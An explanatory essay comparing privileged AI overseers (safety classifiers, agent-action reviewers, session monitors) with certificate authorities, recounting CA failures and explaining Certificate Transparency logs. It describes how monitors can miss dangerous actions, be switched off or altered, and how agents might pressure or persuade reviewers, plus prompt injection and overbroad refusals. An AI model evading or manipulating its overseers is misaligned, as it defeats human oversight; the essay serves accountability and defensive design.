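# Holding privileged AI overseers to account: what certificate authorities and public logs teach

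## What a privileged overseer is, and what it has in common with a certificate authority

Companies that run AI systems increasingly put one program in charge of another. A language model drafts an answer, and a classifier decides whether the user receives it. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser) proposes to delete some files, and a separate model decides whether to allow it. Such a program is an overseer, meaning a monitor, classifier or control service that makes decisions about an AI system which no other component may overrule. Overseers make mistakes like any other software, and no other component has the authority to correct them.

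The web has had a similar problem for longer. Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. For years, browsers accepted any certificate a CA signed, and there was no public record of those certificates. After intruders broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011, browser makers gradually required CAs to enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can read and no one can alter undetected. How much of that reform could work for AI overseers depends first on how similar they are to CAs.

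### Three kinds of overseer

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers between the model and its users. Anthropic describes them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions.

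An earlier Anthropic design shows how such a classifier can check every exchange with little extra computation. A lightweight probe reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which Anthropic says adds about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on that design, reports that it refused 0.05% of production traffic. That rate is a share of traffic and Fable 5's is a share of sessions, so the two can't be compared directly, but Fable 5's classifiers clearly have a much broader scope. Anthropic also deliberately tuned them to be cautious, which shows how heavily an overseer's strictness depends on its owner's decisions.

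An AI monitor can also stand between an agent and its tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", which became the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. File reads and edits inside the project go through unexamined. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. The classifier examines the action again, reasoning step by step, only if the first verdict is "block", and the second verdict stands.

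OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent called Auto-review approves or denies each request to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached Auto-review, which approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

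Control services decide what an agent may reach or whether it may keep running. In Google's Chrome browser, the model that plans an agent's steps can propose websites to visit, but a separate gating function decides which ones are relevant to the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The planner cannot add a site to either list without the gating function's approval, though the first version of the system had only the second list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long session from start to finish and can pause it.

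None of these overseers has final authority over people. The user can resume a session that OpenAI's monitor has paused. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, can deny it again if its policy puts that class of action beyond the user's control. Claude Code's classifier has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An administrator can turn auto mode off entirely. All of these systems are overseers because the agent and its tools have no such options.

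### Why designers forbid an override, and what it costs

Developers train the working agent to finish the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. An agent that could overrule its reviewer would be ruling on its own request. Letting the agent argue with its reviewer may also give it too much influence. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the auto mode classifier's input, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer does receive the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning.

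The other worry is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page turn an agent against its user. Chrome therefore has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes the planner's proposed actions when they don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about each action and no unfiltered web content. If the planner could overrule the critic, an attacker who hijacked the planner could too.

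A person could give the second opinion, but the evidence that this helps with routine approvals is weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They were working in a practice environment and had nothing at stake, which probably made them careless, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Still, catching six of 116 missed commands is a small benefit compared with the interruptions.

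If nothing can overrule an overseer, its wrong decisions stand. Shielding it from manipulation also deprives it of context. Anthropic's classifier cannot distinguish a job number that an agent looked up from one it made up, because Anthropic strips the lookup from the classifier's input. Adding a component with power over the overseer only moves the problem, because that component then becomes the overseer and the same reasons apply for letting nothing overrule it.

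### Five ways an overseer fails

An overseer can approve what it should stop, block what it should allow, be altered, be off when everyone assumes it is on, or treat some users differently from others. Anthropic and OpenAI have together provided examples of nearly all of these.

Approving too much is the failure that developers measure most. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its user's wishes, the first published version of auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Misses can have large consequences. One technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards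 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Anthropic suspended access to the model for a time and restored it with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Blocking too much is less dramatic but can affect many more people. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away people asking about lab results or symptoms. It did so because it judged that misuse of a frontier model in biology could be catastrophic. The blocks were more a policy choice than a malfunction, but people who asked about a blood test still got a weaker model.

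Two months later Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that define what it should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Anthropic authorised and announced this improvement, but a user would find it hard to notice an unauthorised change of the same size, since the product's name and interface would be the same and more requests would succeed. Some overseers are designed to be easy to alter. The Codex reviewer follows a written policy that a company can partly replace and a user can customise locally, although the company's version takes precedence. An agent could also try to alter its overseer, and auto mode's default rules block an agent from modifying its own permission settings.

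The Next Web reported the clearest case of an overseer that was off in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces the cause to a configuration switch meant for internal testing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the switch kept the biological-risk classifier from blocking anything on the system that collected feedback from about 50,000 people, and it also disabled the classifier's logging. Anthropic could look for misuse later only because the conversations themselves had survived. It scanned them with another model, had people read 62 that the model flagged, and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. Oversight can also have gaps because it covers too little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did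 not extend to every training and inference run that used tools.

Unequal treatment need not be wrong. Anthropic openly offers vetted organisations Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Unequal treatment becomes a problem when the people affected cannot tell it is happening. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The company had disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and within a day or so of the launch it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The example is imperfect because this overseer sorted people by what they asked, but one that sorted them by name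 could stay hidden in the same way, since each user would see only their own answers.

### How a browser comes to trust a website

A browser that connects to a bank needs the bank's public key, which is paired with a private key that the bank keeps secret. The bank signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Getting the right public key is hard because someone who controls the network between the browser and the bank, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, could send their own key and pose as the bank.

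A certificate solves this with the help of a third party. The bank applies to a CA and proves that it controls its domain name, for example by responding to an email that the CA sends to an administrative address at that domain. The CA then signs a certificate, which states that this public key belongs to this domain between two dates. The bank's website presents the certificate to every browser that connects, and the browser checks the signature with the CA's public key, which came with the browser's software. Usually a "root" CA signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, which signs the website's. The browser then checks that the chain leads back to a root it trusts, that each signature is valid and that the certificates are in date. The website must also show that it holds the matching private key, so copying its certificate isn't enough to impersonate it.

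A root programme is the body at a browser or operating-system maker that decides which CAs its software trusts as roots. These CAs must follow common industry rules, undergo yearly audits and publish the intermediate CAs they have approved. In August 2020, Firefox trusted 147 root certificates from 52 organisations, and Windows trusted 255 from 101.

The browser doesn't check which CA the bank chose. A certificate for the bank's domain from any CA on the list will pass, even if that CA is in another country and the bank has never dealt with it. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) therefore calls each of the hundreds of root CAs a single point of failure. As an invented example, if each of 52 organisations had a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or about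 41%. Every website would be exposed to that risk, however carefully its owner had picked a CA.

AI agents don't currently have this multiplication problem, since each agent typically has only one overseer. But an overseer resembles a CA in that other software acts on its decision without re-examining the grounds for it. Codex runs a command because the reviewer approved it, much as a browser opens a page because a CA signed the site's certificate.

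### The roles side by side

| On the web | In AI oversight | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Overseer | Makes a decision that others act on |
| Certificate | Approval | States that something is in order |
| Browser | System that acts on the approval, such as a tool server | Accepts the statement without redoing the work behind it |
| Domain owner | Person whom a wrong approval harms | Suffers from an error without having taken part in the decision |
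| Root programme | Whoever appoints the overseer: the model's provider, or an administrator at a company using it | Chooses whom to trust and can stop trusting them |

The browser and the tool server are both relying parties, meaning that they act on a statement they trust. A CA's typical error is misissuance, which is signing a certificate that breaks the rules or giving one to somebody not entitled to it. An overseer's equivalent error is a wrongful decision, an approval or a block that its stated policy does not support. Wrongful blocks have no close parallel on the web, because an applicant whom one CA rejects can go to another, while a Fable 5 user cannot choose a different classifier.

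The analogy is weakest in comparing a domain owner to a person harmed by a wrong approval, because it is often hard to tell that an overseer's verdict was wrong.

### What accountability means

Accountability is the ability to identify every party responsible for a failure without blaming any innocent party. Treitz uses this definition in a formal analysis of certificate logs, where a party is responsible if it helped cause the failure by departing from the agreed procedure.

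Suppose an agent wipes a company's customer database. The overseer may have approved the command against its own policy, or it may have denied the command and the tool server ran it anyway. Or an unauthorized employee may have swapped in a laxer policy, which the overseer then applied correctly. Two of these failures can also combine. For example, if the laxer policy still forbade the deletion but weakened a check on the tool server, both the employee and the tool server would be at fault. A record that showed only the deletion could not distinguish these cases, and the overseer's maker would probably take the blame in all of them.

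In a system that meets this standard, every failure leads to a named party, so the absence of any name is evidence that nothing failed. Anthropic's contractor system lacked this property. It produced no biological-risk alerts for about a year, which would be expected if nobody had misused the models, but also if the classifier was off.

Accountability is different from prevention. Certificate logs aim to expose a false certificate early and show which CA signed it, but they do not stop the CA from signing it, and any punishment happens elsewhere. Likewise, perfect records of auto mode's decisions would not have changed its 17% miss rate. Records can reduce failures indirectly if the responsible party expects discovery and has something to lose. A CA could lose its business, but a classifier has nothing to lose, so the pressure has to fall on the company that built it or put it in charge.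 When a harm cannot be undone, such as the publication of a secret key, even a quick and correct finding of blame comes too late for the person affected.

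## How certificate authorities failed and who noticed

Four CA failures have good public accounts of what went wrong, how long it lasted and who found out. Intruders caused the failures at Comodo and DigiNotar in 2011. TurkTrust and eMudhra made mistakes that went unnoticed for 16 and 18 months respectively.

### Comodo and its reseller

Comodo, then one of the larger CAs, let some resellers check applicants on its behalf. These resellers could log in to Comodo's system and order certificates, which it signed without anyone at Comodo reviewing the requests. On 15 March 2011 an intruder used an Italian reseller's access to order nine certificates, for sites that included Gmail, the login pages of Yahoo and Skype, and Mozilla's site for Firefox add-ons. The intruder did this without ever touching Comodo's signing keys.

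By its own account, Comodo noticed within hours, while the intruder was still using the login, and revoked all nine certificates. A CA revokes a certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid. This gave weak protection because most browsers at the time accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the CA's revocation server, and an attacker who controls the victim's network can block that server. Browser makers therefore added the nine certificates to blocklists inside their software. Jacob Appelbaum, a developer at the anonymity project Tor, spotted the unexplained blocks in the public source code of Chrome and Firefox and worked out that someone had compromised a CA. Comodo published its account on 23 March, eight days after the intrusion.

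### DigiNotar's six weeks of silence

Intruders broke into DigiNotar's web servers in June 2011, took over its signing servers, and signed their first false certificate, for Google's domain, on 10 July. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and counted at least 531 false certificates in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). The true number may be higher, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruders controlled, and the intruders had tampered with the logs. The signing servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

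During a routine check on 19 July, DigiNotar found certificates that matched no order. It revoked them and hired a security firm, but did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch government, whose own websites relied on DigiNotar's certificates. It also missed the Google certificate, which someone began using in early August to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran.

Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the CA's server whether a certificate is still valid. In August, DigiNotar's server received such requests about the false Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. This is only a rough count of victims, since a household may share one address and a phone may use several. The server reported that the certificate was valid. DigiNotar had a record of the attack on its own equipment for more than three weeks, but apparently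 nobody read it.

A Gmail user in Iran exposed the breach in late August by asking on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a certificate warning. Google had recently built into Chrome a short list of the signing keys it would accept on certificates for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar's was not on it. Other browsers had no such list and showed no warning. Even Chrome would have accepted a false DigiNotar certificate for most other sites. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

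### TurkTrust hands out signing power

Every certificate contains a field stating whether its holder may sign further certificates, which an ordinary website should not be allowed to do. In August 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust gave two customers certificates that allowed it, because settings meant for testing had ended up on its live system. Each customer could then have signed a certificate for any website in the world, though neither seems to have realised it.

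TurkTrust revoked one of the two certificates at the customer's request. The other customer, Ankara's public transport authority, used its certificate on a mail server for more than a year, then installed it in December 2012 on a firewall that inspects staff's encrypted traffic. Such a firewall produces its own certificate for each site that staff visit. Normally, only computers that the employer has set up in advance accept those certificates, but any browser would accept ones signed with the authority TurkTrust had given this customer.

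On 24 December 2012, Chrome blocked one of these false certificates, issued for Google's domain, using the same built-in list of keys that had exposed DigiNotar. Google traced it to TurkTrust, and the browser makers blocked both signing certificates and announced the incident on 3 January 2013. TurkTrust denied that anyone had meant to spy, and the firewall explanation is plausible. The discovery depended on luck, because the list covered few sites outside Google. If staff had avoided Google's services, the firewall could have gone on producing false certificates for much longer.

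### eMudhra and the number 4

In April 2025 the Indian CA eMudhra created eight intermediate CAs, six to sign certificates for websites and two to sign certificates for software. The next month Sectigo, as Comodo's certificate business is now called, also signed all eight, so that software that trusted Sectigo's root would accept them. The private keys of the eight intermediates were the numbers 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

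The keys were elliptic-curve keys. Such a scheme starts from a fixed, published point on a curve, usually called G. The owner picks a secret number d and publishes d × G, the point reached by adding G to itself d times under the curve's own rules of arithmetic. Computing the published point from d is quick, but recovering d from that point is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, as it should have been here, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ candidates.

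Each of eMudhra's secret keys fitted into one byte, which allows only 255 possible values, since a byte has 256 and zero is not a valid key. To recover a key, anyone could compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. The key 4 took four steps and the largest took 237. Because G is the same for every key, one list of 255 points was enough for all eight. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all of them on a laptop in under a second.

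Helme, a web security researcher, points out that nothing about these certificates looks wrong. The point 4 × G is as valid as any other, and the certificates pass every structural check. The only way to find the flaw is to try small numbers as the private key. The usual questions after a key theft are pointless here because there was no theft. Anyone who had seen one of the certificates since April 2025 could have worked out the key.

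eMudhra blamed the flaw on a script error in its key ceremony, the procedure in which a certificate authority generates its signing keys. The company said the error created weak keys alongside the intended ones, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026).

### A missed warning and two audits

Sectigo came close to finding the problem in June 2025. A CA publishes signed lists of the certificates it has revoked, and Sectigo found that the signatures on six of eMudhra's lists did not match the keys in the corresponding certificates. The lists belonged to the six website CAs with the single-byte keys. CAs must explain such faults in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company wrote that a manual process had used the wrong key. It published corrected lists on 6 June and promised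 automated checks, and Mozilla closed the matter in July.

Only the private key 4 can produce a signature that matches the public key 4 × G. If the corrected lists verified, as eMudhra reported, the company must have signed them with its single-byte keys, 16 months before anyone raised the alarm. It may have signed the faulty lists with the strong keys it had meant to use all along, which would fit its later account of the script. In that case, the company resolved the mismatch during its investigation by switching from strong keys to weak ones. This is an inference from the two accounts. The report leaves it out, and eMudhra has not confirmed it.

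Sectigo's first email had gone unread in a spam quarantine for two days. Industry rules give a certificate authority 24 hours to investigate such a message and reply with preliminary findings, so the delay became a second incident, filed in Mozilla Bugzilla (2025).

Two independent audits also missed the flaw, according to a company statement reported by Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. A company has little reason to invent that detail, though it might emphasize it to spread the blame. The statement doesn't specify what the auditors examined. An auditor who checked that staff followed the ceremony script could have found everything in order, because the error was in the script itself.

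### From report to block in three hours

On Saturday 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported the eight keys to eMudhra and to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and signed a short message with each key as proof. According to Jackson's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Firefox fetches its blocklist in the background, so users did not need to restart it. Google blocked the certificates in Chrome the same evening. The disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) dates Apple's block to 19 October and Microsoft's to 20 October.

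eMudhra marked the eight certificates as revoked by 09:38 UTC on Sunday, according to The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026). Makers of other software got a private warning on Monday, and Mozilla went public on Tuesday. It also removed the eMudhra root from NSS, the certificate library that many other programs borrow from Mozilla. Jackson warned that some websites would stop working for users of those programs until the sites obtained new certificates.

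### What the empty logs prove

The public certificate logs contain no website certificate from any of the eight issuers. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject certificates without proof of logging, so an attacker could not have used these keys against people using those browsers at their default settings. This protection is the clearest success of the logging reform in the case.

The empty logs do not prove that nobody forged a certificate. Many programs never check for proof of logging, so a forger targeting them would have had good reason to keep the certificate out of the logs. Helme lists the download tool curl, the languages Python, Go and Java, and most package managers, which fetch software components for developers. Most such programs also ignore revocation by default, so neither eMudhra's nor Sectigo's revocations protected them. Some installers download a script over an encrypted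 connection and run it without further checks, so a forged certificate would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. The logs also cannot rule out misuse of the two software-signing keys, because browsers require logging only for website certificates.

The logs could not have revealed the flaw earlier either, because they record what a CA signs, and these CAs had signed nothing for log watchers (people who check the logs for wrongful entries) to question. The evidence was in the issuers' own certificates, which were public the whole time.

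The best evidence of misuse comes from Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026). Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026) summarises its figures. In about a week from 21 October, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted roughly 22,000 attempted connections involving certificates from the weak issuers. About two thirds went to test sites that let people check their own software. Nearly all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently used the leaked keys to make their own certificates. Around 160 involved certificates for other parties' domain names, and one of those certificates was dated less than an hour after the flaw became public.

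Cloudflare found no sign of interception. The 160 looked like certificates that someone had installed on a server, and the mismatched names would have caused an error in any case. But the measurements began a day after the announcement, so they can't rule out misuse in the previous 18 months. They also might not show a targeted attack on a few victims.

Cloudflare also used the pages that screen out bots to run about 50 million tests of whether visitors' software would still accept the bad certificates. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected them. Between 30% and 40% of copies of Android WebView, the component that displays web pages inside phone apps, accepted them. So did more than half of the software in traffic from large networks, which came mostly from automated programs. Because the sample is full of bots, it reveals little about people's exposure, but bots are the kind of software that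 ignores logs. Patching slowed after the first few days. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that the original certificates run until April 2040 and that outdated software may keep accepting them until someone updates it.

### eMudhra leaves the business

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website-certificate business. Its chairman said the business brought in 1% of revenue and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. The next day Google's and Mozilla's root programmes complained about slow answers. Mozilla had received no reply to questions it sent on 20 October. eMudhra apologised on 26 October. Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reported the appointment of KPMG as outside reviewer four days later.

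The damage also spread beyond the first eight issuers. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust. Mozilla merged two reports from ordinary users who could not open Indian government websites into its main case, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), which was still open on 10 November.

### Counting the failures

Famous cases are a biased sample because paperwork errors don't make the news. Nicolas Serrano, Hilda Hadan and Jean Camp reviewed the public record more systematically in their 2019 paper, *A Complete Study of P.K.I.* They collected over 1,300 reports of CA misconduct or error, studied 379 in detail and sorted them by cause. Software bugs were the largest category, at about a quarter. A little under a fifth happened because CAs had misread the rules or did not know them. Break-ins caused only a small share.

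That count gives DigiNotar the same weight as a certificate with a badly formatted field, so it measures how often CAs err but not which errors cause the harm. It also includes only reported failures. Serrano, Hadan and Camp recorded whether the CA had disclosed each incident, which is not quite the same as recording who discovered it.

eMudhra's own file is more specific on that point. Of eight of its Bugzilla reports since late 2024, outsiders prompted six. Sectigo was behind the two from June 2025 and Wayne the one from October 2026. Google discovered that a safeguard against reusing compromised keys ignored older certificates, as described in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse*. An outside researcher's email led to the revocation of 449 certificates, according to a Mozilla Bugzilla report from 2025. And Chrome's root programme noticed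 that eMudhra had registered four CA certificates about two months late, a lapse by then more than a year old, as set out in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates in CCADB* (2025).

eMudhra found the other two itself. Its routine monitoring caught a fault filed in Mozilla Bugzilla in 2025, and it reported another late registration, also in Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). These eight are not all of the company's reports, and a CA with better internal checks would presumably have a better ratio.

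Larger CAs also need outsiders to notice their failures. In April 2026 an attacker sent a malicious file through the support chat of DigiCert, a major CA, and obtained 27 software-signing certificates, which were then used to sign malware. DigiCert learned of this from an external researcher (NewMaxx, 2026, *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise*).

### Which of these conditions AI overseers share

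| Case | Cause | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed first | Further time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo | Misused reseller login | Hours | Comodo | About a week |
| DigiNotar | Intruders on the signing servers | 9 days from the first false certificate | DigiNotar | About 6 weeks |
| TurkTrust | Test settings on the live system | 16 months | Google, through Chrome | 10 days |
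| eMudhra | Faulty key generation | 18 months | An outside researcher | 3 days |

An attacker who wants a false certificate can pick the easiest CA to fool. The blog Unmitigated Risk makes this argument about Fina, a small CA that issued certificates it should not have. Large CAs can also be the weak point, as Comodo and DigiCert were. Browsers later dropped Symantec, which was even larger.

An AI agent typically has only one overseer, but people can often reach the same model by several routes, and an attacker needs only the least guarded one. Anthropic's contractor system was such a route because its biological-risk classifier was switched off. Delegation also poses the same problem it did for Comodo. Someone who can edit a reviewer's policy can get wrongful approvals without breaking into the reviewer, just as someone with the Italian reseller's login could get fraudulent certificates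 without stealing Comodo's keys.

Two of the four cases were errors, and in the larger count errors far outnumber break-ins. AI overseers also fail through error. The switch that disabled Anthropic's classifier was meant only for testing, as were TurkTrust's settings. Overseers also make errors of judgement, such as auto mode's misreadings of consent, which have no real counterpart in a CA's signing software.

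In this small sample, the companies noticed the break-ins within days, but the errors lasted more than a year and outsiders had to find them. One possible reason is that an intruder leaves traces that match no order or customer, while a misconfigured system appears to work normally. DigiCert's break-in is a counterexample. The eMudhra keys suggest that direct testing can catch errors of this kind. Trying 255 numbers would have exposed the keys, and sending the contractor system one request that the classifier was supposed to block would have exposed the switch.

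Outsiders could detect bad certificates because websites show their certificates to every visitor and Chrome had an independent record of which keys Google used. AI overseers also need outsiders to find their failures, but their approvals usually stay inside the systems of the company that runs the overseer or of its customer. Someone harmed by a wrong approval may never see it, and a researcher who did see it would often need the conversation and the policy to tell that it was wrong.

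People delay disclosure to protect themselves or to give others time to prepare. DigiNotar kept quiet about a failure that would drive away customers, and meanwhile people in Iran lost the privacy of their email. In the eMudhra case, a three-day delay gave software makers time to prepare, and the forgery made within an hour of publication suggests the delay was justified. Companies that run AI overseers have DigiNotar's motive, since admitting a failure can drive away customers or invite regulation. CAs now answer publicly to root programmes, but an AI developer that supplies its own overseer acts as both CA and root programme, so it has no equivalent body to answer to.

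## How an append-only public log works

The intruders at DigiNotar were able to tamper with the company's logs. An append-only log lets outsiders detect such tampering, even by the log's operator. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 6962, sets out the design that browsers still rely on. A second version of the standard exists, but Treitz knows of no software that has adopted it.

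### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. RFC 6962 uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a very different one. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find a file that matches a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Someone who has kept only the 32 bytes can therefore check years later whether a file is the original.

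A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs so that a reader can check one certificate without downloading the entire log, which can be several terabytes. If the log operator instead hashed the log as one file and published the result, any later change to an old entry would still change the hash, but the reader would need the whole file to check one certificate.

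### Building the tree

Each entry first gets a hash of its own, the leaf hash:

leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero. Neighbouring hashes then combine into inner hashes, this time with a byte of value one in front:

inner hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The log repeats this until only one hash remains, the root hash, which depends on every entry and on their order.

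Without the two prefixes, different logs could have the same root hash. A log with two entries whose leaf hashes are a and b would have the root SHA-256(a ‖ b). A log with a single entry consisting of the 64 bytes a ‖ b would have the same root, so a dishonest operator could swap one log for the other. With the prefixes, the input to the first hash begins with a one and the input to the second with a zero, so the roots differ.

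The number of entries is rarely a power of two, so the standard has a rule for uneven trees. The left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. This is the standard's own example, with the entries numbered from 0 to 6 and the standard's letters for the hashes:

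```
            root
         /         \
      k               l
    /   \           /   \
  g       h       i       j
 / \     / \     / \      |
a   b   c   d   e   f     |
|   |   |   |   |   |     |
0   1   2   3   4   5     6
```

The log signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary is called the tree head, and readers who save it can later check the log against it.

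### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose a reader has entry 3 and the tree head, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The log supplies three hashes, c, g and l. The reader computes the rest:

- d, the leaf hash of entry 3
- h, from c and d
- k, from g and h
- the root, from k and l

If the result matches the root hash in the tree head, entry 3 is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the log, the log's operator would have to find hashes that lead to the same root, which is as impractical as finding a file to match a given hash.

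A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved a tree head when the log had three entries and comes back when it has seven. The old root combined g, which covers entries 0 and 1, with c, the leaf hash of entry 2. The log now supplies c, d, g and l. The reader computes the old root from g and c and compares it with the root in the saved tree head. The reader then computes h from c and d, k from g and h, and the new root from k and l, and compares the new root with the one in the new tree head.

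Because g and c go into both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both versions of the log. If the operator had replaced entry 1, the leaf hash b would have changed, and so would g. Neither the original g nor the altered one would produce both the old root and the new one. The reader can detect the replacement without downloading any of the entries.

Both proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries contains at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof contains at most one more. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

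### From submission to inclusion

When a bank orders a certificate, the CA wants to put the log's receipt inside it, but the log can't sign a receipt for a certificate that doesn't exist yet. The CA therefore first signs a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a "poison" field that makes browsers reject it. The standard treats signing a wrongful precertificate as equivalent to misissuing the certificate.

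The CA sends the precertificate to the log, along with the chain of certificates leading up to a root that the log accepts. The log rejects anything without a valid chain, which keeps out spam and ties every entry to an identifiable CA.

Under the 2013 design, the log immediately returns a receipt, which for certificates is called a signed certificate timestamp. The receipt contains the log's identity, the time and a signature that also covers the certificate's contents. It commits the log to adding the entry within the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. Because browsers require receipts from more than one log, the CA collects several, copies them into the final certificate and gives it to the bank. The log periodically adds the waiting entries to its tree and signs a new tree head. Nobody can obtain an inclusion proof for an entry until then.

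Until then, a browser that checks the receipt knows only that someone with the log's key signed a promise to add this certificate. If the log adds every entry on time, a false certificate can be in use for at most one merge delay before log watchers can see it. But a log could issue a receipt and never add the entry, which Treitz calls an omission attack. The receipt and the missing inclusion proof would together be evidence against the log, but only someone who had seen the receipt would know to ask for the proof, and a log watcher reading the published entries would find nothing wrong.

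None of the browsers that Treitz examined checks for itself that a certificate is in the log. This is partly for speed and partly for privacy, since asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. A valid receipt also doesn't mean that the certificate is genuine. Laurie and colleagues point out that the domain's owner may not have looked at the log, or the CA may have refused to revoke the certificate.

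A day's delay in logging would be a more serious weakness for AI overseers. An agent's command takes effect within seconds, so a tool server that acted on a receipt alone could delete a database long before the overseer's approval appeared in the log.

### Logs as static files

A log of the 2013 type runs on a database and computes a response to each request. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also operates logs, has abandoned this design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in all of 2013, and its logs cost close to a million dollars a year in cloud services. It had already split the logs into six-month sections, but a section still took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when its database hit a size limit. Readers who tried to copy whole logs overloaded the databases.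 Slowing those readers down protected the databases but delayed the discovery of false certificates. The expense also discouraged other organisations from running logs.

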